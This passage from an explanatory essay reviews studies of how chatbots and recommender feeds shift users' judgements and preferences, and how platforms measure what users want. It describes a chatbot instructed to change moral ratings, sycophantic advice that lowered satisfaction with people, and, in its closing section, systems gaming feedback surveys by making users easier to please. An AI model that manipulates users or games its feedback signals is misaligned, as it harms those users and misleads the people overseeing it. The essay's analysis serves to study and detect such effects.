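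Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This is weaker evidence of harm than a difference between the assigned groups would have been, because people who are already lonely may use a chatbot more.

### Personalised and flattering advice

If talking about personal matters makes people more inclined to confide in a chatbot, the effect might be stronger with a chatbot that remembers them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a related idea in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model remembered earlier sessions, another group's had a written profile of the user based on a long questionnaire, and the third group's was given no information about them.

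Over the five days, people changed their views of how competent and useful the models were and how close they felt to them. Repeated use explained more of this change than personalisation did. The type of personalisation did affect how much people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice. Akbulut and colleagues also report that seeking advice from an AI can influence people's stated willingness to seek it from humans.

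Every participant talked to a model, so comparing the groups shows the effect of personalisation, not of using a chatbot at all. The evidence about repeated use comes from changes over time, which could partly reflect answering the same questions every day. The researchers also rewrote the model's instructions to make it more restrained, because in a pilot with 119 people it had sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation.

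An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues describe, supports the same conclusion. It varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user and found some effects on attachment. Access to past conversations had no effect on how appealing people found the chatbot or on their social and emotional health, but it made them see the chatbot more as a friend than a tool.

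Flattery may matter more than memory. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that people who repeatedly received sycophantic advice became less satisfied with their interactions with other people. Training on user ratings can encourage such flattery. Lower satisfaction could lead to a change in whom people choose, though it isn't such a change itself. For example, a friend who sometimes disagrees may seem less pleasant after a week with an adviser who never does. Because the friend hasn't changed and the user may have learned nothing new about her, this would be closer to a fundamental preference change than one that came from learning that strangers are kinder than expected.

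### A chatbot told to change moral judgements

None of these chatbots was told to change what people wanted. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested one that was told to influence people. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who was bad at her job, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, it discussed the act and tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

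The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Participants rated the acts again straight after each chat, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later:

| Acts | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
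| Neutral chat | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot changed people's moral values and that the effect grew over time. But ratings can also change without persuasion, through regression to the mean. Someone who gives an act an 8 on a bad day might usually give it a 7, and will probably answer closer to 7 the next time. Regression to the mean lowers high ratings and raises low ones, as the chatbot was meant to do. This doesn't show up in the neutral row because that row combines high and low first ratings, whose changes tend to cancel out.

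The researchers' overall measure of persuasion has the same weakness. A fall in a rating from 8 to 7 counts as 0.125 in favour of persuasion if the chatbot argued for leniency, but as −0.125 if the chat was neutral.

Teng and colleagues therefore also split the neutral acts by whether people had first rated them above or below 5. Straight after the chats, ratings had changed significantly for the acts the chatbot argued about but not for comparable neutral ones. This is good evidence of an immediate effect, but not necessarily of persuasion. Discussing an act gives someone a reason to reconsider her rating, whereas after five minutes of talking about pets she can simply repeat it. A neutral discussion of the same act would have been a better comparison.

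The evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. The researchers compared the second rating with the third, two weeks later. Ratings fell significantly for neutral acts with high first ratings, but did not change significantly for acts where the chatbot had argued for leniency. The researchers interpreted this as lasting persuasion, but it also means that the gap between the two sets was shrinking. Suppose both sets start at 7.5. The leniency set falls to 7.0 after the chatbot's arguments and stays there, while the neutral set stays at 7.5 after the chat and then falls to 7.1. After two weeks, the leniency set is still 0.5 below its starting point, but the neutral set has fallen by 0.4 without any persuasion, so only 0.1 can be credited to the chatbot.

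Teng and colleagues do not report how the first and last ratings compare for persuaded and neutral acts that began at similar levels, which is the comparison needed to test for regression to the mean. Regression seems less likely to explain the whole rise of about 1.5 points where the chatbot argued for strictness, but that result comes from only 26 people.

The study also gives less evidence about values than its title suggests. The chatbot was instructed to raise points such as foreseeable harm, or the pressure someone was under and whether the damage could be undone. A participant who decides that the manager's decision is easy to reverse has changed her mind about the case, but her view of favouritism may not have changed. The results also don't show that people failed to notice the influence. Teng and colleagues infer this because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and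 convincing, but someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it.

### Values that moved and moved back

A chatbot may affect people's priorities even when it takes no side. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 American adults three dilemmas, one after another. In one, someone had to choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying in a city they and their partner liked. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

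Only the second dilemma involved AI. Three groups discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, under instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. From the questionnaires, the researchers calculated a personal-focus score,

(4 × OC + 3 × SE) / 7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST) / 10.

OC is openness to change, SE is self-enhancement (values such as achievement), CO is conservation (values such as tradition), and ST is self-transcendence (concern for others). The multipliers are the numbers of questions about each. The researchers first subtracted each person's average rating, so the score measures which values matter more to someone, not how highly they rate everything.

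Right after the conversations, the score had risen by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) more in the chatbot groups than in the group that read the summary. Nearly all of the rise came from self-enhancement, as people rated personal success more highly. Concern for others fell in relative terms, but people's raw ratings of it barely changed.

By the third dilemma, which participants handled without AI in the same session, the groups no longer differed significantly. The chatbot groups' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points, and the other group's had risen by 0.11. The conversations took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra time thinking about the dilemma may have produced some of the effect. Rahman and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of the extra time from that of the conversation itself.

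A change that disappears within minutes is more like a mood than a fundamental change in preferences, but it could still matter to someone who is deciding about a job during the chat. How favourably people rated the chatbot did not predict how far their priorities moved, so their ratings would be a poor warning sign.

### Which changes last, and which are changes in preference

The experiments differ in whether anyone intended the change, when the researchers last measured it and what kind of attitude it affected:

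| Experiment | Instructed to persuade? | Last measurement | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, short chats | No | Straight after the chat | Beliefs about each partner, and choice of partner |
| Shi and colleagues, 28 days | No | End of the trial | Stated choice of company |
| Akbulut and colleagues | No | End of the fifth session | Attitudes to disclosure and advice |
| Teng and colleagues | Yes | About two weeks later | Moral judgements of particular acts |
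| Rahman and colleagues | No | Next task in the same session | Value priorities, which then moved back |

Only Teng and colleagues measured again after a delay, and only their chatbot was instructed to persuade. These experiments therefore don't show that an unintended effect outlasts the use of the chatbot. In the 28-day trial, a preference developed during a month of use, but the final survey took place while the conversations were still recent.

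The firmest evidence of lasting change concerns beliefs. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which GPT-4 durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by deliberately arguing with them about facts. Deliberate attempts to change values can also have lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, without a chatbot, whose effects on people's values were still detectable four weeks later.

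Choice of company is the clearest preference in the table, but it is also the easiest to explain by learning. To separate learning from a change in what people want, researchers could first have everyone talk several times to both an AI and a human listener, so that they know what each is like. They could then randomly assign people to a month of personal conversations with the AI, with a person or with neither. After several weeks without assigned conversations, they could offer everyone a real session with either kind of listener and record which kind each person chose. If the groups still differed, the difference would be hard to explain by new information or a passing mood.

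Such an experiment should also include people's friends as an alternative to the AI, since a person might come to prefer an AI to a stranger but not to a friend. In the short chats the alternative was a stranger, and in the 28-day trial it was an unspecified human.

These experiments tested only the chatbots that the researchers happened to use. None compared a chatbot trained to keep people coming back with one trained only to answer well. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether any patient listener would produce the shift towards AI companionship or whether training on users' reactions makes it stronger.

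## Inferring what people want from behaviour a system has influenced

A developer who wanted to serve users' preferences without changing them would still have to estimate what they are. Most of the evidence would come from people who already use the product. Their choices depend on what it has offered them, and perhaps on how it has changed what they want. Any objective that scores outcomes by a person's preferences, whether initial, current or final, needs such an estimate.

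### Two users with the same clicks

Suppose Nadia and Omar both used to watch half the gardening videos and a quarter of the political ones that an app offered them. Last month they both watched ten political videos and no gardening ones:

| User | Political videos offered | Political videos watched | Gardening videos offered | Gardening videos watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
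| Omar | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Nadia has lost interest in gardening. Omar would still watch half the gardening videos he came across, but the app offered him none. Their clicks are the same, and only the record of what the app offered shows that Nadia turned gardening down. If the app had stopped offering it to her too, the two records would match, and no analysis of them could show whose taste had changed. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well, so more data of the same kind doesn't help.

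An app that learns from clicks can easily influence the behaviour it learns from. If it infers from Omar's viewing that he prefers politics and stops offering him gardening, it never gets the clicks that could show the inference was wrong.

Even with a full record of offers and choices, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats this as a basic difficulty for both economists and computer scientists. Suppose a woman watches a language lesson instead of a comedy whose enjoyment she scores at 2. She may enjoy the lesson more and score it at 3, or she may score it at 0 but expect the language to be worth 5 points to her later. If the app switched to lessons that were just as watchable but taught nothing, she would lose nothing in the first case but would lose her whole reason for watching in the second. To choose between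 the explanations, researchers have to assume something about how far ahead she looks.

Errors in measuring tastes can also affect some groups more than others. Suppose a fifth of users prefer gardening and the rest prefer politics, and the app's guess about each user is right 70 per cent of the time. The app then correctly labels 14 per cent of all users as preferring gardening, but gives the same label to another 24 per cent who prefer politics. Since most users with the gardening label prefer politics, an app that tries to please as many people as possible will show everyone politics.

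Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, proves that if measurement errors follow the same bell curve for both groups, larger errors reduce the share of recommendations that go to the minority's favourite content. Haupt also claims that this share can never exceed the minority's share of users when errors are symmetric between the groups, but that is too strong. If 20 per cent of users preferred gardening and the app guessed right 90 per cent of the time for both groups, it would show gardening to 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26 per cent of users.

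### When people watch more than they want

These examples assume that people want what they choose to watch. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop that assumption. They compare a platform to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because a guest keeps emptying it, even though the guest may wish the bowl were out of reach.

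In their model, an impulsive self and a considered self share one screen. The impulsive self reacts first to each item. With probability p the item appeals to it, and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. After each item, there is a probability q that the considered self still wants more. Until it has had enough, each item is worth v on average, and after that further items are worth nothing. Every item also costs W, the value of what the user could be doing instead. A visit's expected value to the considered self, and its expected length in items, are

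value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the items that the considered self wants and the second covers the extra ones that the impulsive self adds. If the value would be negative, the considered self doesn't visit at all. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, more tempting content has these effects:

| Chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self (p) | Items per visit | Value of a visit |
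|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Visits are longest when p is 5/6. The user then watches ten items on average and gains nothing from them. If the content becomes any more tempting, she stops visiting. A platform that measured only the length of visits would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

Better content can also lengthen visits. If p is 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.875, the user watches eight items and the visit is worth 8 points. If p is 0.75 and q is 0.8, she also watches eight items, but the visit is worth only 2 points. The platform can't distinguish these visits by the number of items watched.

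Tempting content isn't always bad for her, because it may also be more enjoyable. If v = 2 + 0.8p, for example, a visit is worth 5 points when p is 0 and 6 when p is 0.5. As p rises further, the visit's value falls but its length keeps growing until p is about 0.9, so longer visits are better for her over only part of the range.

Nobody's tastes change in this model, so people can regret what they watched even when the feed hasn't changed what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as the user's real ones. This is reasonable for someone who wishes she had stopped earlier, but it is still a judgement about which self should count.

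How long people watch can depend on what a recommender shows them. In a small experiment, *WatchLens* (2026) gave the same 30 students two kinds of recommendations in turn over four days. The students watched for longer when the recommendations came from the same category as the current video than when they were spread evenly over five categories. We can't tell from their viewing times which kind of recommendations they would have preferred.

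### Discovering a taste and acquiring one

People may also choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. In *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) describe a consumer whose true tastes never change but who has to estimate them from experience. Whenever something turns out better or worse than she expected, she revises her estimates to fit everything she has tried.

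Suppose a video app's user thinks gardening videos are worth 3 to her and political videos 7, when each is really worth 5. If she watches a political video by itself, she expects 7, gets 5 and learns that she overrated it. If the app always serves one of each and she judges them together, she expects 10 and gets 10. Nothing surprises her, so she keeps making both mistakes.

A mixture of videos can even make one of her mistakes worse. She estimates that two gardening videos and one political one are worth 13 in total, but they turn out to be worth 15. Since she can't tell which videos account for the difference, she may raise her estimates for both kinds, and so overrate political videos even more.

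Trying one good at a time avoids this confusion. Della Lena and colleagues prove that after t experiences of the same overall size, involving n goods, the expected total squared error in her estimates is at least σ²n²/t, where σ² measures how much her enjoyment varies by chance. She reaches this minimum by trying each good alone equally often. With two goods, 100 experiences and a σ² of 1, the minimum is 0.04. If she instead mixed the goods equally in 90 of the experiences and tried each good alone only five times, the expected error would be 0.21, about five times as large.

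A platform that knows nothing about a user's mistakes can slow her learning most by repeating the combinations she has seen most often, because she has little left to learn from them. Recommenders that favour popular items may do this unintentionally. A seller may do it on purpose, since a monopolist in the model sometimes earns more by preserving a customer's overestimate than by correcting it.

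The theory fits a software suite or a subscription better than a video feed, because people usually watch one video at a time and can judge each separately. But it also implies that people never learn the value of something they stop encountering, which applies directly to feeds.

If this consumer comes to love gardening videos, she has discovered a preference she already had. The change in her choices is a derived preference change, because it comes from learning what she enjoys. Helping her discover the preference serves both her earlier and later selves, so a designer doesn't have to decide which should count. The designer does face that question if the system gives her a new taste.

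Offering the same items to groups with different past feeds isn't enough to show whether a taste is new or one people already had but hadn't discovered, because the groups may still be mistaken about different things. To rule this out, researchers would have to wait until everyone had tried everything many times, and by then the shared items might have changed people's tastes too.

### Offering something different

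The most direct way to find out whether Omar still likes gardening is to offer him some. Reinforcement learning relies on such trials. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if it keeps trying every action in every situation, so one common method is to take a random action a small fraction of the time.

Learning from random recommendations is slow for an individual user. If 5 per cent of Omar's 40 videos a month are random and a tenth of the catalogue is about gardening, he gets one randomly chosen gardening video every five months on average. Platforms can learn faster by choosing unfamiliar items that a user has some reason to like.

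*NEXT* (2026) tested a recommender that suggests logical follow-ups to a video, beyond the usual popular ones, on a platform with about 100 million users. Watch time rose by 0.53 per cent and the number of different videos shown by 0.51 per cent, with no significant increase in negative feedback. The paper argues that tests on past records would have undervalued the system, because they reward predicting what people have already watched. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) added a curiosity objective to a video platform's relevance score in another field experiment, with 516,201 people, and viewing time rose by 0.71 minutes per recommendation.

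Exploration therefore doesn't have to drive viewers away. But the gains are mainly in how much people watch, which can increase even as visits become less valuable, so they don't show that people found things they liked better.

### Asking people, and waiting before judging

A survey can show what people want on reflection, which the length of a visit cannot. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop for researchers and staff from seven major platforms. Five of the seven already used surveys about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth the user's time. Platforms usually show these surveys to a random sample of users, whereas most clicks and likes come from a small minority. Since most users never see a given survey, the platforms train models to predict how they would answer. One platform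 said its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with real answers.

Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Several participants had found that people answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world. The answers can still be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predictions of whether users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

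In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by surveys made users more likely to return. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) have since provided some in *Retentive Relevance*, from a large social media platform. Straight after a video, whether or not people had watched it, they asked them how likely they were to come back for more posts like it. The 63,708 answers, from 18 countries, were better than engagement or two other survey questions at predicting who would return the next day. Ranking partly by predicted answers also increased retention. But someone who watches compulsively could honestly answer "very likely" without being glad to return.

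In another survey, Meta asks a random selection of users how well a video matches their interests, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Social Media Today reports that before these surveys, Meta's recommendations matched users' true interests only 48.3 per cent of the time. Meta says in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) that using the answers increased engagement, retention and satisfaction.

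*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) also trained a recommender on survey answers and found that people watched for longer in a seven-day test. It interprets this as lasting value to users, but a week of longer viewing is weak evidence of that.

A longer test can reverse the result of a short one. Facebook removed some measures of quality, including one that penalised clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months.

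Some platforms instead wait until a user's next visit to ask about the last one. This gives people time to regret what they watched, but it misses anyone who never returns. Asking about life in general is less useful for everyday decisions, because changes to ranking typically shift measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which is too little for most experiments to detect.

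### Letting people say what they want

Users can also tell a feed what to show by blocking a topic or asking for less of something. These requests can contradict their clicks. In 2022, Meta noted that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see fewer posts like it.

Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that only a few per cent of their users used such controls, other than choosing whom to follow. Facebook was still urging people to use a "Not Interested" button on its short videos in October 2025, according to ETCentric's *Meta Updates Recommendation Algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025). The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling.

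The requests people do make are informative. In 2022, Facebook used signals such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post to predict what people would dislike. Ranking by these predictions improved answers to the "worth your time" question by 3.3 per cent and reduced the prevalence of viral inflammatory posts by 8 to 10 per cent.

The settings people leave in place may be poor evidence of what they want. When Meta let people choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72 per cent did, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. An assistant that treated these settings as considered preferences would reach very different estimates of how many people wanted the numbers hidden, depending on the default.

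### Which answers a system can shape

Any of these measures may become less reliable once developers train a system to raise it. Quality scores are the hardest to raise by changing users, because a post gets the same score whoever sees it. But a system can still favour posts that the scoring model overrates. The scores also reflect the raters' standards rather than what a particular user wants.

Random trials are also hard to manipulate if separate software picks the items, because the system can't control which evidence it gets. But the system may already have changed the person who responds. If the feed caused Nadia to lose interest in gardening, a random trial would show the loss accurately but not its cause. A designer would still have to estimate what she would have wanted without the feed (the no-system baseline).

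Surveys are easier to game. Random sampling prevents a system from choosing who answers, but not from influencing the answers. The system could raise "worth your time" scores by finding better videos or, as Alice's assistant did, by making people easier to please. Delaying the survey helps if the influence wears off, but Bob, once converted, would still approve of his feed a week later. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can also try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question it can use to justify a controversial change.

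Controls have similar weaknesses. A system that can change what people want can also change what they ask for, and a company can make a control hard to find. Users also game controls, for example by reporting posts they disagree with so that fewer people see them. The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.

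A company could check for gaming by keeping one survey out of training and giving it to randomly chosen users of both the new system and an older one. If the new system improved answers to the surveys used in training but not to the one kept out, it may have learned to earn good ratings without serving people better. This check would miss a change in preferences that left people more satisfied by every measure, because they would answer all the surveys according to their new preferences.
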